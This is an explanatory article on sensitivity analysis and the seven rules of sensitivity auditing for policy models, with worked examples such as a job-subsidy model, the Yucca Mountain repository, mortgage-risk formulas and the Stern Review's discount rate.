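# Sensitivity auditing and responsible-modelling principles, and their application to AI forecasts

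## What sensitivity analysis measures and what it leaves out

Sensitivity auditing applies seven rules to examine a mathematical model whose results people use in a policy debate. The auditor checks how much the model's result changes when its uncertain inputs change. The auditor also examines the people and choices behind the model, such as who built it, what they assumed, whose question they chose to answer and whether an outsider could repeat the work. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) set out the rules in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, a title that likens obscure modelling to the Latin that elites once used to keep others from understanding them. In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors restated much of this as five principles for responsible modelling in a *Nature* comment known as the manifesto. The same questions apply to forecasts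 of AI progress, a newer kind of model.

All of this builds on sensitivity analysis, an older statistical technique, and is hard to follow without it.

### How a model becomes evidence

A policy-facing model is a mathematical model whose results someone uses, or offers for use, in a public decision. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many jobs a hiring subsidy would create. The subsidy is open to a sector with 2 million workers and cuts the cost of employing someone by 5%. The ministry's economists guess that firms with half of those workers will claim it, and that a firm takes on 0.8% more staff for every 1% fall in labour costs, a ratio economists call an elasticity. They multiply these figures to get an estimate of 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 40,000 jobs.

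The four numbers are the model's inputs. Modellers often use the word "parameter" for an input that describes how the system behaves, such as the elasticity. Multiplying the numbers is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about the model's form. By multiplying, the economists assume that hiring rises in strict proportion to the saving and that no firm outside the scheme loses business and sheds staff.

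The minister and the newspapers see "40,000 jobs", but not the guess about take-up, which stays in a spreadsheet. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a real example, the often-repeated 50% chance of keeping global warming under 2°C if greenhouse gases stay at or below the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The article warns that such numbers are "nowhere near as crisp as they appear", because many small uncertainties multiply into a large one.

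### Two questions about a result

Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a model's prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies which uncertain inputs contribute to that uncertainty.

Suppose the economists admit that the elasticity could be anything from 0.2 to 1.4 and the take-up anything from 30% to 70%, with every value in each range equally likely. For an uncertainty analysis, they run the model thousands of times, drawing both inputs at random from their ranges each time (a Monte Carlo simulation), and look at the spread of results. The mean is still 40,000 jobs, but the possible results run from 6,000 to 98,000, with a standard deviation of about 20,000. The sensitivity analysis then divides that spread between the two inputs, so that the ministry knows which one to research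 further.

Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis depend on each other. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) point out in their book chapter *Sensitivity auditing* that a result with almost no uncertainty leaves the analyst nothing to divide among the inputs, while a result with a huge uncertainty may support no conclusion. Both analyses also require the analyst to choose and defend which inputs to treat as uncertain, what range and distribution to give each, and which measure of importance to use. In economics and finance, "sensitivity analysis" often means what statisticians call uncertainty analysis, so a report can include a "sensitivity analysis" that doesn't identify any influential inputs.

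### Dividing up the variance

The standard measures work with the variance, which is the average squared distance of a result from its mean. Call the result $Y$ and the uncertain inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and suppose that the inputs are independent of each other. The first-order index of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The inner part of the formula is the average of $Y$ over all possible values of the other inputs, with $X_i$ held fixed. This average is computed for every value of $X_i$. If the averages differ a lot, $X_i$ matters by itself, and the index expresses their variance as a share of the total. $S_i$ is also the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of $X_i$. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a ratio that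 the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' built the modern version in the early 1990s, and these measures are now named after him.

First-order indices miss interactions. An interaction is the part of an input's effect that depends on the values of other inputs. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, picks it up:

$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

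Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. We fix those inputs, vary $X_i$ over its range and record the variance that remains, then average that variance over every setting of the fixed inputs. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) shows how the two measures are related. For a model with three inputs, the total variance splits into seven shares that add up to 1. There is one share for each input alone, such as $S_1$, one for the interaction of each pair, such as $S_{12}$, and one, $S_{123}$, for the effect that arises only when all three act together. The total index of the first input is the sum of every share with a 1 in its label: $T_1 = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. If a model only adds up separate effects, $S_i = T_i for every input, so a gap between the two indicates an interaction.

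For the job subsidy, the elasticity has a first-order index of about 0.75 and the take-up about 0.21. The remaining 0.04 of the variance comes from their interaction, so the total indices are 0.79 and 0.25. The ministry should study the elasticity, because knowing it exactly would remove three quarters of the variance, on average, and roughly halve the standard deviation.

The next example also multiplies two inputs, $Y = X_1 \cdot X_2$, but with different ranges. Both inputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, so each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. With $X_1$ fixed at any value, the average of $Y$ is $X_1 \cdot E[X_2] = 0$, so $S_1 = 0$, and by symmetry $S_2 = 0$. But $Y$ still varies, with variance $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$. With $X_2$ fixed instead, the remaining variance of $Y$ is $X_2^2/3$, which averages to 1/9 over the range of $X_2$. The total index is therefore $T_1 = (1/9)/(1/9) = 1$, and by symmetry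 $T_2 = 1$.

Neither input has an effect by itself, but each contributes to all of the variance through their interaction. The total indices add up to 2 because both include that interaction. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) gives the same result for two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean zero. It also covers an alternative measure, taken from the theory of how to divide winnings among players, which attributes half of the variance to each input. Which measure is better depends on what one wants to know. The total index is the one to use when deciding whether an input is safe to ignore, since a value near zero means that the input does almost nothing, either alone or through interactions. A first-order index of zero does not rule out an effect through interactions.

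The subsidy model and this one use the same formula, but their sensitivity indices are very different, entirely because the analyst chose different ranges for each.

### Changing one input at a time

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. Many modellers use a simpler one-at-a-time analysis. They set every input to its standard value, move one up and down, note the change in the result, and put it back before going on to the next. The advantage of this method is that modellers know which input caused the change, because only one has moved.

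The simple method fails on $Y = X_1 \cdot X_2$ when both inputs range from −1 to 1 and the analyst starts from the midpoint, zero. With $X_2$ held at 0, $Y$ stays at 0 as $X_1$ moves from −1 to 1, and the same happens when the inputs are swapped. The analyst reports that neither input matters, although together they fully determine $Y$. If the analyst starts from 0.5 instead, moving $X_1$ across its range moves $Y$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The measured effect of each input, per unit of change, equals the value at which the other is held.

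That example is contrived, but the subsidy model shows a more ordinary failure. Varying only the elasticity gives 10,000 to 70,000 jobs, and varying only the take-up gives 24,000 to 56,000. This ranks the two inputs correctly, but an analyst who took the wider range as the uncertainty would miss the cases where both guesses are wrong in the same direction, which extend the range to between 6,000 and 98,000. In a safety study, the missing cases may matter most. In Saltelli's example of a chemical reactor, a runaway reaction needs a particular combination of conditions, so an analyst who changes only one condition at a time would not find it.

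When an analyst varies one input at a time, the unexplored share of possible combinations grows very fast as inputs are added. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof. If every input is scaled so that its range has length 1, the possible combinations form a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a "hypercube" for more, with the standard values at the centre. Moving one input by itself can take the analyst at most half a unit from the centre, so every point tried lies within a sphere of radius one half, which touches the faces of the cube but stays away from its corners. The sphere (a circle for two inputs) fills 79% of the square, 52% of the cube and only 0.25% of the hypercube for ten inputs. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) notes that even these percentages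 overstate the coverage, because the points lie only along straight lines that cross at the centre of the sphere.

Global sensitivity indices are averages over the whole cube of possible inputs, and a random sample estimates an average about as well in ten dimensions as in two, provided the model's results are no more scattered. The sample itself still covers little of the cube. Like the points in a one-at-a-time analysis, a thousand random points fill no volume, and they are too few to visit each of a ten-dimensional cube's 1,024 corners even once. If a model only adds up separate effects, moving one input at a time misses no interactions, but the analyst has to establish beforehand that the model is of this kind, and a one-at-a-time analysis can't establish it.

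To estimate total indices, Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues start with $N$ random settings of all the inputs and run the model at each. Then, for one input, they redraw its value in every setting, leave the others alone, and run the model again. Half the average squared change in the result estimates the numerator of $T_i$. They repeat this for each of the $k$ inputs, which takes $N(k+1)$ runs in total. Each comparison changes only one input, but the analysis is global because the comparisons start from points all over the cube. Ten inputs and a thousand settings require 11,000 runs, which a spreadsheet can do quickly but which may be infeasible for a model that needs a day per run. Later surveys of practice found that many modellers don't do global analysis even when their models run quickly.

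### What a perfect calculation leaves out

Even if the ministry uses a global design and as many runs as it likes, its indices describe only the model, over the ranges that the economists entered. In the safety assessment for a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, modellers assumed that water would seep down to the waste at 0.01 to 1 millimetre a year. Measurements made public in 1996 found chlorine-36 from Pacific bomb tests at that depth. For it to have arrived so soon, Saltelli reports, water must have travelled at about 3,000 millimetres a year, which is 3,000 times the top of the modellers' range, so no sampling of that range would have included it.

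A process that the modellers left out is harder still to find, because it has no range. If subsidised firms take customers from unsubsidised ones, some of the 40,000 jobs only replace jobs lost elsewhere, and varying the elasticity and the take-up will not show this. An analyst can partly remedy the problem by writing a second version of the model that includes the lost jobs, adding a switch that selects between the versions at random, and treating the switch as one more uncertain input, but someone has to think of the second version first. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues concede that a sensitivity analysis succeeds only if the analyst has identified every source of uncertainty, which in most cases nobody can prove.

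The question itself may be wrong. The towns that would pay for the subsidy may care about wages, or about whether the jobs will outlast it, and a count of jobs measures neither. Some statisticians call a right answer to the wrong question a type III error. This error matters for policy when the people who framed the question left out a group with a legitimate interest in it.

Analysts may also have an interest in the result. A minister who has already announced the subsidy will not want to hear "somewhere between 6,000 and 98,000". If the economists narrow the elasticity to 0.7–0.9 and the take-up to 45–55%, the result becomes 31,500 to 49,500. Every index they then compute will be correct, but no one can tell from the variance formulas whether they chose the ranges honestly or for convenience. According to Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, regulators tend to play uncertainty down, and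 the companies they regulate tend to play it up, since doubt is a reason to delay a rule.

Someone other than the modeller therefore has to look, and the founders of sensitivity auditing drew on post-normal science to decide who. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, describe this as inquiry suited to issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". In routine research, which the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", fellow specialists can judge the quality of the work. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, Funtowicz and Ravetz argue, the reviewers should include everyone with a stake in the issue, a group they call an extended peer community. Their case is partly democratic and partly about evidence, since people who live with a problem know things that specialists don't. Local residents, for example,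 first noticed the pattern of vague symptoms that doctors now know as Lyme disease. In the subsidy example, the owner of an unsubsidised firm could have told the ministry about the lost customers.

Funtowicz has since stressed, in a short guide to post-normal science, that it is meant to work alongside ordinary expertise, not replace it. Its weak point is quality control, because the firm owner has an interest too, and a wider circle of reviewers lets in lobbyists as well as witnesses. A text published by InSIS, an Oxford research institute, raises the question of how anyone can tell "real science done by good citizens" from "pseudo-science done by bad populists". Funtowicz and Ravetz reply in part that experts have biases of their own, which is true but gives no way to sort good objections from bad ones. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues nevertheless wrote their seven rules on the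 assumption that an extended peer community exists and takes part in the audit.

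## Seven rules for auditing a model, 1981 to 2014

Saltelli and three co-authors circulated the seven rules in October 2012 and published them in a journal the following year. They drew the rules largely from complaints that scientists and economists had been making about models for three decades.

### Thirty years of warnings

In 1981 the environmental modellers George Hornberger and Robert Spear wrote that most simulations have so many adjustable inputs that, "with judicious fiddling", their builders can get virtually any behaviour out of them. The adjusted model often still looks plausible. If a modeller has twenty inputs to adjust and only five measurements to match, many different settings will fit all five but give different forecasts, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the model is right. Saltelli and colleagues compare the use of such models in policy to a computer program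 in a Douglas Adams novel, in which the user enters the decision first and the facts afterwards, and the program builds a chain of logical-sounding steps between them. They add that small statistical models in economics can be manipulated in the same way.

Seven years later the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane attacked the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, in letters to *Science*. He wrote that its analysts described imaginary futures with elaborate equations that nobody could check against facts, and then fed the output of one unverified model into another. If each of four models in such a chain can be out by a factor of two and passes its error on in proportion, the final figure can be out by a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel, but an analyst who has not checked any of the models has no reason to assume their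 errors are independent.

In 1990 the economist Edward Leamer proposed that analysts pick a neighbourhood of alternative assumptions, work out the range of conclusions they lead to, and trust the result only if the assumptions vary enough to be credible and the conclusions lie close enough together to be useful. The job subsidy in the previous section fails this test, because the credible input ranges give results too widely spread to help a minister, and the economists cannot defend the narrow ranges. Leamer called his method "global sensitivity analysis", although it gives a range of conclusions and does not divide the variance among the inputs. Twenty years later he suggested that such methods are seldom used because their honesty "seems destructive".

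An analyst who fails Leamer's test can give up, or cheat by suppressing the uncertainty in the model's inputs because the outputs would otherwise be indeterminate. Funtowicz and Ravetz described this kind of cheating in their 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, and called it "garbage in, garbage out", or GIGO. Programmers use the phrase for bad data that yields bad results, but in Funtowicz and Ravetz's sense the data may be good, and the garbage is the false certainty that the modeller adds. The rules also draw on NUSAP, which the same book introduced as a scheme for scoring the quality of numbers.

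### Rules 1 to 3: motives, assumptions and false certainty

Saltelli and colleagues turned these warnings into a checklist. Saltelli and Funtowicz reworded it for *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2014, and Lo Piano and colleagues wrote a third version in 2023.

| Rule | 2013 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check against rhetorical use of mathematical modelling | Use models to clarify, not to obscure | Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics |
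| 2 | Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3 | Detect garbage in, garbage out | Detect pseudoscience | Detect garbage in, garbage out |
| 4 | Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5 | Aim for transparency | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 6 | Do the right sums | Do the right sums, and don't just do the sums right | Do the right sums, not just the sums right |
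| 7 | Focus the analysis on the key question | Focus the analysis | Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses |

Under rule 1, the auditor asks who owns the model, what the owner stands to gain, and whether the model is larger than its task needs. A model fails if its mathematics hides something its users would have questioned in plain words. The standard example is the formula banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to price collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundled as many as 2,000 mortgages each. A bundle is safe only if its mortgages rarely default together. The formula, David X. Li's version of the Gaussian copula, uses a single number, a correlation coefficient, to describe how closely any two defaults are linked.

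The estimated risk depends heavily on that correlation. In a very large bundle of mortgages that each have a 5% chance of default, the formula puts the chance that more than a fifth default at about 0.4% if the correlation is 0.1, and at 4.3% if it is 0.3. Analysts estimated the correlation from a short period in which house prices were rising and joint defaults were rare, so the bundles looked safe until prices fell.

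A badly estimated correlation falls under rules 2 and 3, but rule 1 also applies because of the incentives. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that part of the purpose of these models was to get as much as possible of a poor mortgage rated AAA, the top grade, and the sellers profited from those ratings. Saltelli and Funtowicz go too far in saying that rule 1 would have made all this clear. An auditor who asked who was making money would have had grounds for suspicion, but someone would still have had to doubt the correlation.

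Rule 2 requires the auditor to look for the model's assumptions, including every number that somebody had to supply to make the model run and everything the modellers left out as irrelevant. The auditor then ranks the assumptions by how much they influence the result and how well they are supported. Those with strong influence and weak support need the most scrutiny, and the model fails the audit if they stay hidden.

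John Kay, a British economist, found made-up figures in the scheme that the UK's transport department used to assess projects. Planners had to enter the value of people's time in 13 different activities, both for the present and for 2053, and the average number of people per car in 2035 at each time of day. Nobody knows these values, but every cell in the spreadsheet has to be filled, so someone has to invent them. The department published its figures on an official website, which made them look like data and gave planners who downloaded them little reason to ask where they came from.

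Assumption hunting can lead people to reject a model. In 2011, Laes and two co-authors analysed an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident and listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions. Stakeholders who were shown this work largely rejected the model as a policy tool because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. Saltelli and Funtowicz accept that assumption hunting may simply add to an existing argument, but they doubt that more modelling, with more assumptions, would settle it either.

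For rule 3, the auditor checks whether anyone has understated or overstated the uncertainty to suit a case. Signs of understated uncertainty include overly narrow input ranges and spurious precision. Saltelli and Funtowicz illustrate spurious precision with a museum guard who says that a fossil is "60 million and 9 years old" because it was 60 million years old when he started the job nine years ago. A published plan for feeding the world predicted that farmers would need 438 million fewer hectares of cultivated land by 2050. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the area under cultivation today is itself uncertain by about 20%, which makes the third digit implausible. Inflating uncertainty also breaks the rule, as tobacco companies did for decades to dispute the evidence that smoking harms health.

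The name of rule 3 has changed twice. Funtowicz and Ravetz had used "pseudo-science" as another word for GIGO, and in 2014 it became the rule's title. By 2023 the title was GIGO again, although one of that year's worked examples still has the old heading. Calling a model "pseudoscience" accuses the people who chose its inputs, whereas "garbage in" describes only the inputs. The definition in Issues in Science and Technology also covers motive, describing modellers who ignore or hide uncertainty so that their results will fit a policy they prefer.

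### Rules 4 and 5: checking early and in the open

Rule 4 is advice for modellers as much as for auditors. Modellers satisfy it by testing their own assumptions before they publish, and fail it if a critic tests them first. Saltelli and colleagues take the idea from an econometrics textbook by Peter Kennedy, whose commandments include confessing "in the presence of sensitivity" and anticipating criticism. Once a critic has exposed a fragile assumption, the public tends to dismiss the whole model, including its sound parts. This happened to the Stern Review on climate change, whose team ran its sensitivity analysis only after an attack on its discount rates. Models of diet and disease carry the same risk. Modellers who lack data on one country's diet may borrow another country's figures or fill the gaps with an algorithm, and Lo Piano and colleagues suggest testing how far the choice of method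 changes the result.

Under rule 5 the auditor asks whether outsiders can understand the analysis and, if possible, repeat it. The model behind a study of childhood obesity policies in the European Union failed this test because it was proprietary and outsiders could not examine it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, set a similar standard in 2002 so that the public could see how far an agency's result depends on the agency's analytic choices.

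Openness helps only if someone checks the model, and Saltelli and colleagues concede that scientists have little incentive to reproduce a model unless it is already controversial. Even when someone does check, they may find an error too late. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that public debt above 90% of national income was unsafe. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst later found a coding error in the work, but the figure had already entered the debate over austerity, and the correction did not end that debate.

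Saltelli and Funtowicz add a more debatable corollary, that policy should use simple models and complex ones should be confined to speculative research. Simple models are easier to check, but they can still rest on wrong assumptions. The subsidy model in the previous section had only four inputs, yet it left out the jobs lost at other firms. Applied strictly, the corollary would also keep most climate models out of climate policy.

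### Rule 6 and the Yucca Mountain model

Rule 6 concerns type III errors, or right answers to the wrong question. The auditor asks whose question the modellers answered and who might lose from the decision. A model fails if people with a legitimate stake would have asked for a different calculation. One cause of these errors is that modellers tend to examine whatever is easiest. Saltelli and colleagues call this lamp-posting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

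Their example in 2013 was the Yucca Mountain safety model from the previous section, taken from *Useless Arithmetic*, a 2007 book by Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis. The model had 286 sub-models. Saltelli and colleagues write that the modellers put water percolation at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year, and that they had to raise the estimate by four orders of magnitude, to about three metres a year, because of the chlorine-36 from bomb tests.

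Other accounts imply three orders of magnitude, and the difference depends partly on the starting point. Three metres is about three and a half orders of magnitude above the top of that range, more than five above the bottom, and about four above a point around the middle on a logarithmic scale.

Neither figure describes how the input changed. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014) lists the values that successive assessments used for the present climate. In 1984 the modellers tried 0.1 and 0.5 millimetres a year, and in 1991 they used an average of 1. In 1995 they ran two versions, one centred on 0.02 and the other on 1.25. The figure rose to 7.7 in 1998, when they had more observations, and fell to 4.1 in 2000. The 1998 figure was about six times the higher 1995 value and nearly 400 times the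 lower one. *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* (Tyler, 2020) reports even lower early estimates of 0.003 to 0.02 millimetres a year, and later ones of 5 to 10. The later estimates are between 250 and about 3,300 times the early ones, so a revision of three orders of magnitude is possible, but only from the lowest early estimates.

The three metres a year from the chlorine-36 is a speed, whereas a percolation rate is a volume, the depth of water that passes through the rock in a year, averaged over the whole area. According to *Chlorine-36 Validation Studies at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Paces, Neymark and colleagues, 2003), the original finding implied that some water had reached a depth of 200 to 300 metres within 50 years, or 4 to 6 metres a year. A little water can run quickly down a crack while the average over the mountain stays at a few millimetres a year.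 *Hydrology of Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, from the US Geological Survey, gives an average of 5 to 10 millimetres a year and describes the fast pathways separately. The 3,000-fold gap in the previous section compares a speed with a volume, so it does not measure the error in the modellers' input.

The chlorine-36 finding is in dispute. Paces and colleagues tested 40 new samples, mainly from a fractured zone where earlier researchers had reported the bomb-test signal, and did not find the signal. Scientists at Los Alamos then analysed further samples and got results consistent with the original claim. Tyler writes that the work stopped in 2006 because the money ran out, before anyone had settled the question.

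The modellers' real mistake was in the structure of their models. Saltelli and colleagues blame them for treating the rock as uniform when it is full of fractures (Saltelli and colleagues call it granite, but it is volcanic tuff). But the fractures were already known in 1983, when the earliest detailed description of the site's hydrology put the downward flow of water at about 6 millimetres a year, largely through fractures. Flint, Flint and colleagues, in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, judge that description closer to the view of 2000 than perhaps any model in between. Rechard and colleagues note that the 1991 assessment included an alternative version in which water flowed mainly through fractures, well before anyone reported the chlorine-36 evidence.

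This makes Yucca Mountain a better example for rule 2 than for rule 6, since the modellers asked the right question but relied for years on a poor assumption. The choice of site did involve a wrong question. Tyler notes that much other government land in the region had similar geology, and that Yucca Mountain drew attention because no one planned to test weapons there. A safety model of one site, however many sub-models it has, cannot show whether another site would be safer.

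By 2014 Saltelli and Funtowicz had moved the 286 sub-models to rule 1, as an example of a model too complicated even for experts to understand. For rule 6 they used a better example, in which Stuart Lane of Durham University and his co-authors worked with residents of a place that kept flooding. Engineers had spent years modelling the stream's flow and the costs and benefits of flood defences. They had not considered storing water upstream, because their software filled in every hollow in the landscape to make all water run downhill. With the residents' help, the team built a new model that could include upstream storage.

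### Rule 7: from focus to technique

The wording of rule 7 has changed the most. In 2013 Saltelli and colleagues wanted a single sensitivity analysis of the one result the policy depends on, covering the whole chain of models at once. An analyst with three scenarios, for example, should treat the choice of scenario as one more uncertain input instead of repeating the analysis for each. They compare this to testing a scaffold made of several coupled stairs, which nobody does by shaking one stair at a time, an image they borrow from Sam Savage's book *The Flaw of Averages*.

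The 2014 title of rule 7 keeps the word "focus", but the text beneath it is mostly a ban on one-at-a-time analysis. It adds an argument about the baseline, the set of standard values from which such an analysis starts. Those values may be expert opinions, averages of measurements or the output of another model, so the baseline is itself an assumption that the analyst ought to vary. The 2023 wording covers only technique, so modellers could now satisfy rule 7 with a flawless analysis of an output that is irrelevant to any decision, and the auditor would have to fault them under rule 6.

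### Auditing as a tax inspector does

Saltelli and Funtowicz compare their method to a tax audit. A tax inspector checks whether a firm's accounts are honest once they are finished, and doesn't help to run the business. A sensitivity auditor likewise arrives when the developers have finished adjusting their model and someone wants to use the result in a policy decision. The auditor aims to keep "those who run the numbers honest", not to improve the model, and judges how much weight the result can bear in that decision. At a public inquiry, for example, the answer may be none, even if hydrologists have learned a great deal from the model.

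The comparison with tax inspection only partly holds. Tax inspectors can demand documents and have a written law to apply, whereas sensitivity auditors have no such powers and none of the seven rules has a pass mark. The timing also varies, since Rule 4 applies before publication. The flood team went well beyond inspection by replacing a standard model with a new one. Lo Piano and colleagues write that auditing can help people build a defensible model as well as critique an existing one.

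Saltelli and colleagues call the rules a minimum of due diligence and warn that following them does not guarantee that a modeller will avoid major blunders. A failed audit is therefore more informative than a passed one, because outsiders have a reason to distrust the result if modellers have ignored the rules, but a model can satisfy all seven and still be wrong.

### Edwards's objections

Tamsin Edwards, a climate scientist who studies uncertainty in environmental models, answered the 2014 article in PLOS's *Whether environmental modellers are wrong*. She was sympathetic, and the 2013 paper had quoted her blog as a hopeful sign. She agreed that modellers should publish their code and data, noted that universities and funders tend to penalise those who do, and enjoyed the term "lamp-posting". Her main complaint was about motives. She argued that modellers who assess only part of the uncertainty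 may lack computing power, staff, time or statistical skill, or may fail to imagine what could go wrong.

The text of rule 3 supports her. The 2014 version defined pseudoscience by its purpose, which an auditor cannot see. The auditor sees a narrow range or a long string of digits, which could come from a small budget as easily as from a wish to mislead. Rechard and colleagues write that in 1984 the scientists studying Yucca Mountain, for example, did not yet understand how water moves through fractured desert rock, and that the models changed as the measurements came in. Several of the paper's writers worked on the project and have an interest in saying so, but Tyler, who criticises the project, also describes estimates that rose as evidence came in. Edwards's complaint applies less to rule 1, because asking who owns a model and who gains from it is an ordinary check for conflicts of interest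 and accuses nobody.

Edwards also objected that the article hardly acknowledged existing research. Climate scientists were already estimating structural uncertainty, which comes from a model's form and from processes it represents badly, and their methods went beyond the sensitivity analysis in the rules. She cited the projections that the UK uses to plan how it will adapt to climate change. Her criticism of the article is fair, but it applies less to the rules, since an auditor who follows rule 2 should ask about a model's form. Edwards herself said that many published studies still don't try to quantify structural uncertainty.

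Her third objection was practical. Modellers who have carefully tuned a model may need tactful persuasion before they loosen it and accept a wider range of results, and in her experience "slinging accusations" would not help. She would rather show them past cases in which ranges proved too narrow, and point out that results with honest ranges last longer. Neither side offers evidence beyond experience. Her approach should work on modellers who want to be right, but it would do little with someone who is paid to reach a particular answer, and the authors wrote rule 1 with that person in mind. Lo Piano and colleagues gave no reason when the title of rule 3 went back to GIGO in 2023, and they still describe understated uncertainty as "strategic behaviour", so her point about motives applies to the latest version too.

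Edwards pointed out on the PLOS blog that the authors had made an unexamined assumption of their own. They had cited the rising number of retracted papers as a sign that science was becoming less reliable. She wrote that the number could also rise because more people are checking or because journals are retracting older papers.

### Audits as a means of obstruction

Saltelli and colleagues admit that anyone who dislikes a regulation can use the rules to demand more documents, another sensitivity analysis or a wider panel of reviewers. In January 2006 the OMB proposed new standards for US agencies' risk assessments. Saltelli and colleagues quote Robert Shull, who saw the proposal as an attempt to "bog the process down, in the name of transparency". They also cite the epidemiologist David Michaels, who reported that when regulators considered a stricter limit on exposure to beryllium, a metal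 whose dust damages the lungs, the industry fought to make the science look more uncertain than it was.

Saltelli and Funtowicz concede that opponents could use a sensitivity audit as a pretext in the same way. They answer that agencies should build models openly from the start, rather than shield them from scrutiny, so that an objector has less to find. This deals with reasonable objectors but not with a company that profits from every month of delay, because every model has uncertain assumptions and the rules don't specify when an audit should stop. Rule 3 offers some protection, since it covers inflated uncertainty and an agency can apply it to the objector's own analysis. But that also takes time, and the old exposure limit stays in force until the dispute ends.

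A quality check can also do harm when nobody means to obstruct. In 2005 reviewers questioned whether the US Geological Survey's work on rainfall at Yucca Mountain met the project's quality-assurance rules. The Department of Energy dropped the Survey's model and commissioned another from Sandia National Laboratories. In Tyler's account, the new team left out most of the site measurements because of the quality questions and used soil properties from Hanford, a nuclear complex in Washington state with completely different geology. The new model generally gave higher estimates of the water entering the mountain than earlier models, so the team adjusted it statistically until the results were closer to the previous estimates. The department's own reviewers did not find the results technically credible, and the federal board reviewing the project saw no strong technical basis for the adjustment.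 The department used the results in its 2008 licence application.

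## Audits of policy models and official adoption, 2010 to 2019

In the years around the publication of the seven rules, the researchers who wrote them and various colleagues tried the method on a forecast of climate damage, an estimate of how much illness power lines cause, a ranking of school systems and a plan for feeding the world. They found serious faults in all four.

### The Stern Review

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern and his team advised the British government that strong, early action on climate change would cost less than the damage it prevented. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), they used a model to estimate that carrying on as usual would cause damage equal to 5% of GDP counting market effects alone, or 11% with a rough allowance for health and the environment.

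Much of that damage lies far in the future, so its present value depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a loss for each year of delay. They usually build the rate from three numbers:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount applied to future costs and benefits only because they come later, $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and $\eta$ reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to a richer person. Stern's team used 0.1% for $\delta$, 1 for $\eta$ and about 1.3% for $g$, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist with a rival model called DICE, objected that this rate was too low. Stern's team then published a sensitivity analysis, and Stern argued that it showed his conclusion was robust.

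Saltelli and d'Hombres examined the exchange in a 2010 paper, *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. In 2011, Saltelli told European Commission officials that he and d'Hombres had reverse-engineered Stern's analysis and found gaps in its coverage of the inputs. Stern had admitted that some assumptions had an important effect, but Saltelli thought he should have admitted that changing the assumptions changed everything a lot. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues report in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (2014) that all sides in the dispute had varied one input at a time.

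Changing one parameter at a time can miss how far the value falls when both change. At Stern's discount rate, a loss of $1,000 in 200 years counts as $62 today. Raising $\eta$ to 2 reduces this to $4.85, and raising $\delta$ to 1.5% instead reduces it to $4, about a fifteenth of Stern's figure. Raising both reduces it to 32 cents, less than a hundredth of Stern's figure.

In *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the auditors conclude that, with all the uncertainties included, the cost of climate damage is too uncertain to support either the case for urgent action or Nordhaus's argument that action can wait. Tol and Yohe (2009) had already found something similar in *The stern review*, using a simple model tuned to match Stern's damage estimates. The results changed greatly with $\delta$, the number of years covered, and the assumed aversion to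 risk and inequality.

Saltelli and Funtowicz later also criticised the Review's precision in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The Review had stated that by 2100 up to 145–220 million more people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa could fall below $2 a day. They doubted that any set of models could predict poverty a century ahead to within about 20%. The Review hedged with "up to" and "could", but those words give readers little indication that the range itself is unreliable.

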